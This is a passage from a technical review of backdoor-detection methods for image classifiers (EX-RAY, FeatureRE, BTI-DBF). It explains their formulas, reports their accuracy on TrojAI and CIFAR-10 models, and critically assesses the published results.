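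The evidence that symmetry matters in general is weaker. In all six comparisons on the TrojAI training models, the two-way method was more accurate than the better of the two one-way versions, but by only 0.4 to 5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues call symmetry "critical to effectiveness", but that overstates these results, since the one-way versions still did much better than plain ABS.

K-Arm's symmetry check also works in two directions, but it compares trigger sizes. SFD needs only one patch and exchanges internal features, so it can still distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one of similar size.

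### Comparing the masks

EX-RAY computes two masks for each inverted trigger. $M_1$ contains the features that separate clean victim images from clean target images. $M_2$ contains the features that separate clean victim images from the same images with the trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if

$$\operatorname{sum}\big(\min(M_1, M_2)\big) > \beta \times \min\big(\operatorname{sum}(M_1),\ \operatorname{sum}(M_2)\big)$$

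The left side adds up the lower of the two masks' entries for each feature map, which measures how much the masks overlap. The right side is the sum of the smaller mask's entries multiplied by a threshold $\beta$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.8, so the overlap must be more than 80% of the smaller mask.

The following example uses an invented layer with five feature maps and two triggers that turn cats into birds. One trigger is a beak-like patch that an upstream scanner might find in a clean model, and the other is a butterfly.

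| Feature map | $M_1$, cats and birds | $M_2$, beak-like patch | $M_2$, butterfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antennae | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wing spots | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Beak | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| **Overlap with $M_1$** | | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| **Overlap needed to count as natural** | | more than 1.36 | more than 1.44 |

For the beak-like patch, the overlap is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$. The smaller of the two sums is also 1.7, so the threshold is $0.8 \times 1.7 = 1.36$. The overlap exceeds it, so the patch counts as natural. The butterfly's mask overlaps with $M_1$ only in the fur, by 0.1. This is below the threshold of $0.8 \times 1.8 = 1.44$, so the butterfly counts as planted unless a further check, described below, shows otherwise. Real feature maps seldom have such clear meanings, but the calculation does not require anyone to name them.

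Dividing by the smaller mask allows for natural triggers that use only part of the difference between two classes. In the whisker example, $M_1$ contains the whiskers and the beak, while $M_2$ contains only the whiskers. The overlap is 1 and the smaller sum is 1, so the trigger passes as natural. If the condition used the larger mask, the threshold would be 1.6 and the trigger would not pass as natural.

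The drawback is that a small mask can fall inside a large one by chance. Suppose a layer has 100 feature maps and an unrelated trigger's mask contains two of them at random. The chance that $M_1$ includes both is about 36% if it contains 60 maps, and about 1% if it contains ten. The comparison is therefore informative only if the optimiser has made $M_1$ reasonably small.

### Letting each mask stand in for the other

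The masks for a natural trigger may also overlap too little. In the example of Alex and Brian with three differing features, one search might return the nose and eyes and the other the eyes and mouth. The overlap of 1 would fall below the threshold of 1.6, so the natural trigger would look planted. Liu and colleagues say masks may differ like this because of the random pairing, an optimiser that stops at a solution that isn't the smallest, or the small number of clean images.

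The cross-check tests whether each mask can replace the other. EX-RAY exchanges the features in $M_2$, which it obtained from the trigger, between clean victim and clean target images. It also exchanges the features in $M_1$ between victim images with and without the trigger. If the classifications swap both times, the masks are functionally similar, and EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural.

With $X_V$ and $X_T$ for the clean images of the two classes, and $X_V + t$ for the victim images with the trigger, the four conditions are

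$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_V)\odot M_2 + g(X_T)\odot(1-M_2)),\ V\big) &> \gamma \\
\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_T)\odot M_2 + g(X_V)\odot(1-M_2)),\ T\big) &> \gamma \\
\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_V)\odot M_1 + g(X_V+t)\odot(1-M_1)),\ V\big) &> \gamma \\
\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_V+t)\odot M_1 + g(X_V)\odot(1-M_1)),\ T\big) &> \gamma
\end{aligned}$$

Here Acc is the share of images that the model assigns to the class after the comma, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. Acc must exceed $\gamma$, so with ten images, at least nine must change as intended under each condition.

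Exchanging the eyes and mouth between clean pictures of Alex and Brian changes the model's classifications, so the cross-check can correct the mistake. The butterfly fails the cross-check because its mask contains mainly the antennae and wing spots, which clean cats and birds don't have. Exchanging the feature maps for those parts therefore changes very little, and the model still classifies the cats as cats.

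The cross-check can only change a verdict from planted to natural, so it reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss some real backdoors. For the polygon triggers in TrojAI's second round, it reduced the number of clean models flagged from 33 to 19 and backdoored models caught from 206 to 198.

EX-RAY labels a model clean only if it classifies every inverted trigger as natural, so each additional trigger, like each separate search, adds a chance of a false alarm. ABS produced an average of 8.5 triggers per TrojAI model. An upstream scanner that produces fewer spurious triggers makes EX-RAY's task easier.

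### Do the masks capture the right features?

One model from TrojAI's second round has a planted backdoor triggered by a purple polygon. Another is clean, but two of its classes are blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a small trigger in each model, and the one in the clean model resembled the target sign's symbol. In the backdoored model, the mask for the trigger had little in common with the mask for the two classes, whereas the two masks were very similar in the clean model.

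Liu and colleagues then used an interpretation technique to find which parts of the image activated the feature maps in the trigger's mask. In the backdoored model, the highlighted area matched the purple polygon, and the maps responded strongly to images with the trigger but not to clean images of either class. In the clean model, the highlighted area covered the inverted trigger and the symbol on ordinary pictures of the target sign. This is good evidence that the masks represented real features in these two models. The researchers report similar results for a few other models, but the sample is small.

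The masks were also informative in the Bush face-recognition example, where the inverted triggers looked like noise. The backdoored model's trigger mask was very different from the mask that separated George H. W. Bush from his son, while the clean model's trigger mask was a subset of that mask.

Simpler comparisons did not separate the two traffic-sign models. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the average feature maps of triggered victim images and clean target images, which was 0.59 in the backdoored model and 0.74 in the clean one. The planted trigger thus made victim images look more like target images inside the network than the natural one did, which is the opposite of what one might expect and of what a scanner would need.

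They also tried DeepLift, an attribution technique that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a classification. Comparing only the most important neurons gave almost equal distances of 0.22 and 0.21. According to the researchers, this is because attribution finds the features that matter for recognising one class, whereas SFD finds the features that distinguish it from another. For example, the octagonal shape may be important for recognising both of the blue signs, but it doesn't help tell them apart.

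### What counts as natural?

SFD assumes that planted triggers consist of features other than those that naturally separate the two classes. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every defence needs some assumption of this kind, because a trigger is just another feature that a model has learned from its data. They show a backdoored ImageNet classifier that tends to label pictures containing a hat as "cat", although hats also appear in untampered photographs. A clean ImageNet model can also classify a picture of something else as "tennis ball" if someone adds a tennis ball to it.

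SFD would probably classify the tennis ball as natural, because it distinguishes pictures in that class. Whether it classifies the hat as natural would depend on the few clean images the defender happens to have. If none of the cats in those images wear hats, hats are unlikely to be in $M_1$ and the trigger should look planted, but it could look natural if many of the cats wear them.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength by how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more such image is added to the training set. A defender who has only the finished model cannot measure this.

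Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail if a planted trigger consists of the target class's own features. They argue that such large triggers are hardly backdoors, since they also work on clean models. In their test, the largest patch taken from a dog picture made clean CIFAR-10 models classify 70% of images as dogs. This argument is little help to a defender who is checking whether the supplier tampered with the model.

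The assumption can fail for clean models too. A butterfly may share features with birds, such as wings, so planted and natural triggers can partly overlap. A patch that fools the model by chance on only a few clean images may also rely on features that have little to do with either class. EX-RAY would then find no natural difference that matches the patch, and would flag the clean model as backdoored.

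## How well does symmetric feature differencing detect large triggers?

Liu and colleagues evaluated EX-RAY on 4,246 models in 2022. Most are TrojAI models, with polygons or colour filters as triggers, and the researchers used only 382 to test for the composite, reflection and hidden triggers that older scanners miss. On those 382, ABS with EX-RAY classified 80% to 88% correctly, compared with 55% to 70% for ABS alone.

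### Composite, reflection and hidden triggers

Each row of the table covers 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, or 17 of each for ImageNet. The reflections are sharp, blurred or doubled ("ghost"), as when thick glass reflects a scene twice.

| Trigger and images | ABS alone: caught / clean flagged | Accuracy | With EX-RAY: caught / clean flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, handwritten digits | 16 / 12 | 60% | 18 / 3 | 88% |
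| Composite, clothing | 12 / 9 | 58% | 19 / 6 | 83% |
| Composite, house numbers | 15 / 7 | 70% | 19 / 4 | 88% |
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 16 / 13 | 58% | 17 / 3 | 85% |
| Composite, faces | 12 / 4 | 70% | 19 / 5 | 85% |
| Sharp reflection, CIFAR-10 | 13 / 7 | 65% | 18 / 4 | 85% |
| Blurred reflection, CIFAR-10 | 12 / 7 | 63% | 16 / 4 | 80% |
| Ghost reflection, CIFAR-10 | 9 / 7 | 55% | 17 / 3 | 85% |
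| Sharp reflection, ImageNet | 12 / 6 | 68% | 15 / 3 | 85% |
| Blurred reflection, ImageNet | 9 / 6 | 59% | 13 / 3 | 80% |
| Ghost reflection, ImageNet | 10 / 6 | 62% | 15 / 3 | 85% |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 12 / 6 | 68% | 15 / 3 | 85% |

Over the five composite sets, EX-RAY raised the number of backdoored models caught from 71 to 92 out of 100 and lowered the number of clean models flagged from 45 to 21 out of 100. EX-RAY only discards triggers, so it can't find more backdoors by itself. The extra detections come from the looser bound on trigger size that it makes practical. This bound was half of the image for composite triggers, a quarter for reflections and about 8% for hidden triggers.

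The 2021 version shows EX-RAY's contribution more directly, because it used the same loose bound with and without the add-on. With a bound of 600 pixels, more than half of a CIFAR-10 image, ABS alone flagged all 5 models with composite backdoors and all 20 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY cleared 16 of the clean models and kept all 5 detections. In the reflection test, it cut false alarms from 17 to 3 of 20. In the hidden-trigger test, it cut them from 16 to 3 of 17 but also lost one of the six true detections.

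In one of these composite backdoors, a car and an aeroplane together made the model classify an image as "bird". The trigger that ABS inverted for "bird" had car features such as wheels, and EX-RAY classified it as planted. A similarly large natural trigger for "dog" had many dog features, so EX-RAY discarded it.

With about 40 models in a row, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. A result of 34 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The differences between datasets are therefore too small to interpret, but accuracy rose in all twelve rows. (The rows aren't fully independent, since the three reflection tests on each dataset share their clean models.)

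The choice of size bound is a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues gave plain ABS the best possible bound for each test, which favours ABS. But they also set a different bound for EX-RAY for each kind of attack, and a defender would not know which attack to expect. They tested EX-RAY's sensitivity to the bound only on TrojAI images and only from 900 to 1,600 pixels, or 2% to 3% of the picture, which is little evidence of how it would perform with bounds of a quarter or half of the picture.

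EX-RAY also outperformed the four scanners that failed in opposite directions on CIFAR-10. With ABS as its upstream scanner, it was 85% accurate on both composite and reflection triggers. Meta-Neural Analysis, the best of the four, reached 73% on composite triggers and 58% on reflection triggers.

### Warps and input-aware triggers

Liu and colleagues also tested WaNet warps and input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 12.5% of the image. They report 82.5% accuracy for warps and 87.5% for input-aware triggers.

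The table's counts for warps contain an error. The experiment had 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, but the table lists 22 backdoored models (17 caught and 5 missed) and 19 clean ones (2 flagged and 17 passed). The printed accuracy of 82.5% is probably right, because catching 15 backdoored models and passing 18 clean ones would give that accuracy and bring both totals to 20.

A patch cannot reproduce a warp, but the work on better optimisers showed that a compact pattern can still activate the backdoor in WaNet models. Liu and colleagues give no results for ABS alone on these two attacks, so it is unclear how much EX-RAY contributed. Cheng and colleagues tested ABS alone on CIFAR-10 warps, using different models and settings, and found it 58% accurate.

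### Colour filters in the TrojAI models

Colour filters are the only pervasive trigger that Liu and colleagues tested on a large scale. The table shows how adding EX-RAY changed the results of ABS on the TrojAI training models.

| Round and trigger | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 88% |
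| 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 87% |
| 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 87% |
| 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 81% |
| 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 86% |
| 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 81% |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms in these six sets. On a small set of ImageNet models with patch backdoors, it removed all seven false alarms and kept all seven true detections.

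Adding EX-RAY to ABS causes more missed backdoors than the paper's summary suggests. Liu and colleagues describe "a small increase of false negatives by 0-30%", but this figure is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY rejected. The number of missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78 for round 2 polygons, and from 39 to 103 for round 3 filters, or 41% of the backdoored models in the round 3 filter test.

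Over all three rounds, ABS alone caught 90% of the filter backdoors and flagged 64% of the clean models. Adding EX-RAY reduced these figures to 67% and 7.5%. Suppose a buyer thinks a model has a 50% chance of containing a filter backdoor. A flag from ABS alone raises that chance only to 58%, while a flag from ABS with EX-RAY raises it to 90%. A pass is slightly less informative with EX-RAY, lowering the chance to 26% instead of 21%.

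These calculations assume that the buyer scans only for filters. A buyer who doesn't know the type of trigger would have to run the polygon search too. In round 2, the two searches together would flag between 32 and 51 of the 552 clean models, depending on how many both searches flag.

The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic because Liu and colleagues chose the size bound, and the SSIM bound for filters, separately for each round. Each chosen value was the most accurate of the three they tried on the same models. For polygons, the least accurate value would have lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points.

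The leaderboard results don't have this problem, because the team tuned its settings on the training models and IARPA then ran the scanner on test models whose labels the team did not know.

| TrojAI round | ABS alone: cross-entropy | ABS alone: ROC-AUC | With EX-RAY: cross-entropy | With EX-RAY: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.74 | 0.324 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.82 | 0.323 | 0.90 |
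| 4 | 0.894 | 0.55 | 0.322 | 0.90 |

TrojAI ranked entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. An entry that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would score 0.693. ABS alone was barely better than that in round 2 and worse in round 4. IARPA's target was 0.3465. ABS with EX-RAY met it in all three rounds, ranking first in rounds 2 and 4 and second to K-Arm in round 3.

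This is good evidence that the whole pipeline works on unseen models of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that comparing features helps, since K-Arm, which judges triggers by size, did about as well.

### How much does the feature comparison add?

Plain ABS flagged many clean models, so any test that discards suspicious-looking natural triggers might improve on it. Liu and colleagues therefore tried several simpler tests in place of EX-RAY. One measures the distance between the feature maps of triggered victim images and clean target images. Another trains a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, on such distances and the models' class scores. Four more use attribution techniques to select important neurons before measuring the distance.

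| Test applied to ABS's triggers | Round 2 polygon | Round 2 filter | Round 3 polygon | Round 3 filter | Round 4 polygon | Round 4 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-map distance | 78.2% | 70.3% | 79.8% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Random forest | 80.7% | 78.1% | 81.6% | 72.4% | 57.5% | 55.6% |
| Best attribution technique | 84.7% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 68.3% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Better one-way exchange | 83.3% | 86.2% | 85.2% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 79.8% |
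| EX-RAY | 88.3% | 87.4% | 87.0% | 81.2% | 85.9% | 80.9% |

EX-RAY was the most accurate in every column, but for round 2 filters it classified only 4 more of the 828 models correctly than DeepLift, the best attribution technique there. Its advantage was clearest for round 3 filters, where every attribution technique lost most of the true detections. DeepLift still detected 78 of the 252 backdoored models, compared with 149 for EX-RAY.

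The simpler tests had advantages that make EX-RAY's small lead over them more convincing. The random forest trained on half of the models, and the researchers picked the best possible cut-off for the distance-based tests. The table also shows that exchanging features, even in one direction, accounts for most of that lead on filters in rounds 3 and 4. But the one-way versions can be erratic. On the ImageNet patches, one caught all seven backdoored models and the other caught only one.

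The choice of layer moderately affects accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared their default, the second-to-last convolutional layer, with the last convolutional layer and one in the middle of the network. The default was the most accurate in four of the six sets and within half a percentage point of the best in the other two. On round 2 filters, using the middle layer reduced accuracy from 87% to 82%, mainly because false alarms rose from 32 to 97. On round 2 polygons, using the last layer cut false alarms from 19 to 6 but reduced detections from 198 to 141.

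The overlap threshold $\beta$ had a similar effect on round 2 polygons. Accuracy was 88.3% at the default of 0.8 and peaked at 89% at 0.85, but was about 83% at 0.7 and at 0.95. Changing $\alpha$, which sets when the optimiser may return to shrinking the mask, or $\gamma$, the success rate required in the cross-check, moved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The cross-check itself added 0.7 to 3 percentage points across the six sets. Liu and colleagues report no such experiments for composite, reflection or hidden triggers, so it is unknown whether the default settings are also the best for those triggers.

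EX-RAY took an average of 12 seconds per trigger and 95 seconds per TrojAI model. ABS took another 337 seconds, so the full scan took about seven minutes. EX-RAY's running time grows in proportion to the number of triggers the upstream scanner returns. A looser bound lets in more triggers, so a scan for large ones could take longer.

### EX-RAY depends on the upstream scanner

EX-RAY can only check triggers that the upstream scanner finds. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues replaced ABS with Neural Cleanse and K-Arm on CIFAR-10, again with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models in each test.

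| Upstream scanner and trigger | Scanner alone: caught / clean flagged | Accuracy | With EX-RAY: caught / clean flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, composite | 7 / 3 | 60% | 14 / 4 | 75% |
| Neural Cleanse, reflection | 5 / 5 | 50% | 10 / 3 | 68% |
| K-Arm, composite | 3 / 1 | 55% | 16 / 6 | 75% |
| K-Arm, reflection | 18 / 15 | 58% | 16 / 7 | 73% |

EX-RAY improved all four results, but none reached the 85% it achieved with ABS. Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY still missed half of the reflection backdoors. The most likely reason is that Neural Cleanse often failed to find a usable trigger, since EX-RAY caught 18 of 20 backdoors in a reflection test when ABS supplied the triggers.

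In the 2021 version, Liu and colleagues say that EX-RAY is not a stand-alone defence and helps little when the upstream scanner misses many backdoors. They recommend tuning the scanner to miss as few as possible and using EX-RAY to remove the false alarms. This is sensible for patches, where loosening the size bound is usually enough to avoid misses. It is less useful when the search formula fits the trigger poorly, because a looser bound may still not produce a trigger that works.

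On round 2 polygon triggers, adding EX-RAY to Neural Cleanse reduced false alarms from 332 to 73 out of 552 clean models, but also reduced detections from 180 to 127. Accuracy rose by about 25 points, from 48.3% to 73.2% according to the paper's table, or from 44.7% to 70.8% according to its text. The table's percentages are probably correct, because they match the counts exactly if there were 276 backdoored models. The table lists 252, but round 2 had 276 with polygons.

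The gain is much smaller when the upstream scanner already works well. A TrojAI entry from the research institute SRI, which trains a classifier on the results of its trigger search, caught 120 of 146 backdoored models and flagged 17 of 158 clean ones. EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 9 but missed one more backdoored model, which raised accuracy from 86% to 88%.

### What if a planted trigger looks natural?

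The comparison can fail even when no one is trying to defeat it, as two TrojAI models in the 2021 version show. One is a clean model that classifies traffic signs, two of which look alike even in their central symbols. ABS found a small, arbitrary-looking pattern that made the model classify one of these signs as the other. The pattern had little in common with the features that distinguish the two signs, so EX-RAY wrongly identified it as a planted trigger.

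The other model has a backdoor triggered by a red polygon. The victim and target signs differ mainly in border colour, one red and the other white. The trigger therefore overlapped with a natural difference between the classes, and EX-RAY wrongly classified the model as clean.

The main objection to symmetric feature differencing concerns triggers made of the target class's own features. Liu and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with parts of a dog picture as triggers and "dog" as the target class. They used 10 backdoored models for each trigger size and 20 clean models.

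| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the image | Success rate on clean models | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8% | 39% | 100% | 10% |
| 120 | 12% | 56% | 100% | 10% |
| 160 | 16% | 63% | 80% | 10% |
| 200 | 20% | 70% | 50% | 10% |

Detection falls as the trigger grows, and at the largest size the scanner misses half of the backdoored models.

The researchers' reply that such large triggers are hardly backdoors is partly convincing. At 80 and 120 pixels, where a planted backdoor would add most to the pattern's existing effect, the scanner detected all 20 backdoored models. But even at 200 pixels the pattern fails on 30% of images in clean models, and a backdoor could make it reliable. Tao and colleagues, from the same research group, later weakened the argument by treating natural backdoors as equally dangerous. The reply also doesn't obviously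 apply to the red polygon, which only shared a colour with the border of a sign.

Two other stress tests used triggered images that resemble the target class inside the network, where EX-RAY makes its comparison. In one, the scanner caught every backdoored model, but the share of clean models it flagged rose from 0% to 65% as the resemblance grew. The clean models had not changed, so the researchers presumably adjusted a setting to keep catching the backdoored ones, although they don't say so. They argue that nobody would use such a backdoored model, because its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to 82%. But a buyer with no better model for comparison may still use it. At an intermediate level of resemblance, the model was still 86% accurate, and the scanner already flagged 35% of clean models.

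In the other stress test, the detection rate fell from 100% to 65% as trigger size increased from 120 to 200 pixels, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. The 75% detection rate given in the paper's main text is the result for 160 pixels.

Liu and colleagues consider it useful to separate planted triggers from natural ones because planted ones seem easier to remove. They retrained five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models on correctly labelled images that carried the inverted triggers. After retraining, the average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97 pixels for planted backdoors, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones. Repairing the planted backdoors also reduced accuracy less, by 1 percentage point compared with 2.8 for natural ones. The researchers call this a first insight and warn that trigger size may be a poor measure of repair for more complex backdoors.

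### Has anyone else tested EX-RAY?

No independent group appears to have repeated the tests on composite, reflection or hidden triggers, so those results depend on the designers' own experiments. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reports the published improvements without retesting them.

The closest thing to an outside check is *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, by Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026). They ran the published EX-RAY code on three groups of Imagenette classifiers, each with 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. One group was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially at different strengths. The backdoored models assign pictures of an unrelated kind of object, outside the ten classes, to a class the attacker chose.

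The researchers measured detection with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. EX-RAY scored between 0.00 and 0.21, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50% to 61%. With only 14 models of each kind, a score of 0.21 could easily be due to chance.

EX-RAY's poor result is only weak evidence about how well it detects large triggers. It looks for a pattern that turns one known class into another, but the backdoors in these models respond to whole images from outside the known classes, with no trigger added to a picture of a victim class. K-Arm scored 0.00 in all three groups. Berta and colleagues included EX-RAY because it was the only method they knew of that claimed to detect composite triggers, which they regard as a related kind of backdoor. Their own method did much better,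 with scores of up to 1.00, but it requires the clean training data and the training recipe, which a defender with only a finished model doesn't have.

Other comparisons have left EX-RAY out. Hossain and Oates (2024), in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, tested seven rival scanners on TrojAI image classifiers and measured accuracies of 77% for ABS and 86% for K-Arm. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) compares nine scanners, including ABS and K-Arm, on five image datasets. Even Cheng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on EX-RAY, used ABS without it when they tested reflection and warping triggers in 2023.

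## Can a large trigger be recovered from the model's internal features?

EX-RAY evaluates triggers that another scanner has found, so it cannot help when a search over pixels finds nothing useful. FeatureRE (Wang et al., 2022) uses the hidden layers in the search itself. It looks for a change to the image that produces the same response in a few neurons every time, and this change can affect every pixel.

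### What triggered images have in common

Suppose a colour filter makes a ten-class model classify every picture as a bird, even though a filtered cat and a filtered ship have few pixel values in common. Wang and colleagues infer that some neurons respond to the filter in the same way whatever the picture shows, and that these responses outweigh the others. The table illustrates this with an invented layer of four neurons.

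| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Cat |
| Clean ship | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | Ship |
| Filtered cat | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0 | Bird |
| Filtered ship | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 | Bird |

Neurons 1 and 2 still depend on the subject of the picture, while neurons 3 and 4 have the values 9 and 0 in both filtered images. Let $a$ be the list of activations, $m$ a feature mask that selects neurons 3 and 4, and $t$ a pattern that holds their values. The filtered images then all lie in the set

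$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\}$$

Wang and colleagues call this set a hyperplane, meaning a flat surface in the space of all possible activations. (Strictly, a hyperplane has only one dimension fewer than the space around it. Here the mask fixes two of the four values, so the surface has two fewer.)

To check the idea, they trained CIFAR-10 models with six known attacks, including a filter, a warp, stripes and an input-aware pattern. They then used an attribution technique to find the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered images, unlike clean ones, had similar values on these neurons. But the researchers plotted only the combined magnitude of the neurons' activations, which can be the same for different sets of values. For example, two neurons with values 3 and 4 have the same magnitude as two with values 4 and 3. The plots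 therefore only weakly support the equation.

### Searching for the image change and the neurons together

A defender knows neither the trigger nor which neurons respond to it. Activations have no fixed range as pixels do, so a search over activations alone might easily find a combination that makes the model predict "bird" but that no image could produce. FeatureRE therefore searches for a feature mask $m$ together with a network $F$ that alters images. $F$ is a U-Net, which takes in an image and returns another of the same size. It can represent a filter, a warp or a pattern that varies with the image.

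Let $A$ be the part of the model up to its last convolutional layer, $B$ the rest, $X$ the clean images and $y_t$ the suspected target class. FeatureRE solves

$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ B((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot t)\big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(X)-X\| \le \tau_1, \qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big) \le \tau_2, \qquad \|m\| \le \tau_3$$

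The scanner alters the clean images with $F$, runs them through $A$, and averages the activations that the mask selects. This average is the pattern $t$. The scanner then overwrites the selected activations of the unaltered images with $t$ and passes the result to $B$. The cross-entropy $\ell$ is low if the model classifies these images as "bird".

The limit $\tau_1$ keeps the altered image close to the original. Its default is 0.15, measured as the average squared change in the preprocessed pixel values, so a filter that changes every pixel a little can satisfy it. The limit $\tau_2$ caps the standard deviation of the selected activations across altered images, by default at 0.25, which keeps the altered images close to a common surface $H$. The limit $\tau_3$ restricts the mask to 5% of the features.

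The optimiser alternates between adjusting $F$ with the mask fixed and adjusting the mask with $F$ fixed. It adds a penalty only when a quantity exceeds its limit. After searching every candidate target class, FeatureRE flags the model if the trigger for any class has a success rate above 80%. In the published algorithm, this is the success rate of the overwritten activations, not of the images that $F$ produces.

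### FeatureRE's results in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE with ten clean images per class. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each trigger.

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filter | 83% | 60% | 53% | 50% | 93% |
| Warp | 78% | 73% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware pattern | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

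K-Arm missed all 20 filter backdoors. But on ordinary patches it made no mistakes, while FeatureRE was 98% accurate and ABS and DeepInspect were 95% accurate. FeatureRE was 90% accurate on warps in models for handwritten digits and traffic signs, with 20 models in each test. It averaged 93% over all six tests.

Two smaller tests covered other triggers that spread over the whole image. With sinusoidal stripes, FeatureRE detected all 10 backdoored models and flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. With ISSBA's faint noise on ImageNet, it detected 4 of 5 backdoored models and flagged none of the 5 clean ones, but five models of each kind are too few to say much.

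Accuracy fell considerably when the defender had fewer than ten clean images per class, but having more than ten made little difference. The researchers attribute the fall to overfitting, which is plausible because a U-Net has many weights and can learn a change that works only on the images it was given. This would be a serious handicap in settings like TrojAI's fourth round, where competitors had two to five images per class.

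The three limits had less effect. In tests on input-aware triggers, changing them one at a time left accuracy between 90% and 95%, though the balance between missed backdoors and false alarms shifted as expected. With $\tau_1$ raised to 0.35, the detector caught all 20 backdoored models but also flagged 3 clean ones, while at 0.05 it caught 18 and flagged no clean ones.

FeatureRE also works better on later layers. Its average accuracy over four triggers was 86.5% when it split the model at the 9th convolutional layer, 89.5% at the 13th and 94.75% at the last. Wang and colleagues explain that later layers separate different features more cleanly, so the response to the trigger is less mixed with the response to the subject.

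They also repaired models by reversing the sign of the activations the mask selects. On CIFAR-10, the planted warp's success rate fell from 98.2% to 0.04%, and the filter's from 99.0% to 0.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. This is good evidence that the masks included neurons these backdoors depended on.

The researchers stress-tested their method on models whose backdoor features did not separate from ordinary ones in this way. Detection accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%. These models classified 87.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary backdoored models, and their average ASR was 93.7% instead of almost 100%. The assumption can therefore fail, but in this test the models that violated it were also less accurate on clean images, which a buyer might notice.

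### BTI-DBF: separating the ordinary features first

FeatureRE searches for the backdoor's features directly, although the defender has no examples of them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* that the ordinary features are easier to find, because the defender has clean images. Their method, BTI-DBF, treats the remaining features as the backdoor's.

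It looks for a mask that lets the model classify clean images correctly from the selected features alone, and makes it fail on the remaining features. With $A$ and $B$ for the two parts of the model, as before, and $y$ for the true class, it solves

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(y,\ B(A(x)\odot m)\big) - \ell\big(y,\ B(A(x)\odot(1-m))\big)\Big]$$

A U-Net $G$ then learns to alter images so that their ordinary features stay the same while the remaining features change as much as possible:

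$$\min_G \sum_x \Big[\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\big\| - \big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big], \qquad \|x-G(x)\| \le \tau$$

Neither formula includes a target class, so one search is enough for any number of classes. The defender then feeds the altered images to the model and takes its most common prediction as the target. The search took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, while Wang and colleagues' UNICORN, which repeats the search for every label, took more than 20 times as long.

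For each attack, Xu, Huang and colleagues tested ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models, each with a different target class, and ran every method five times on each model. The table shows how often each method identified the correct target class. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended image | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Warp | 16% | 18% | 100% |
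| Input-aware pattern | 18% | 22% | 100% |
| Fewer colour levels | 16% | 16% | 98% |

Without the step that separates out the ordinary features, BTI-DBF identified the right target in only 24% of the warp trials and 42% of the blended ones.

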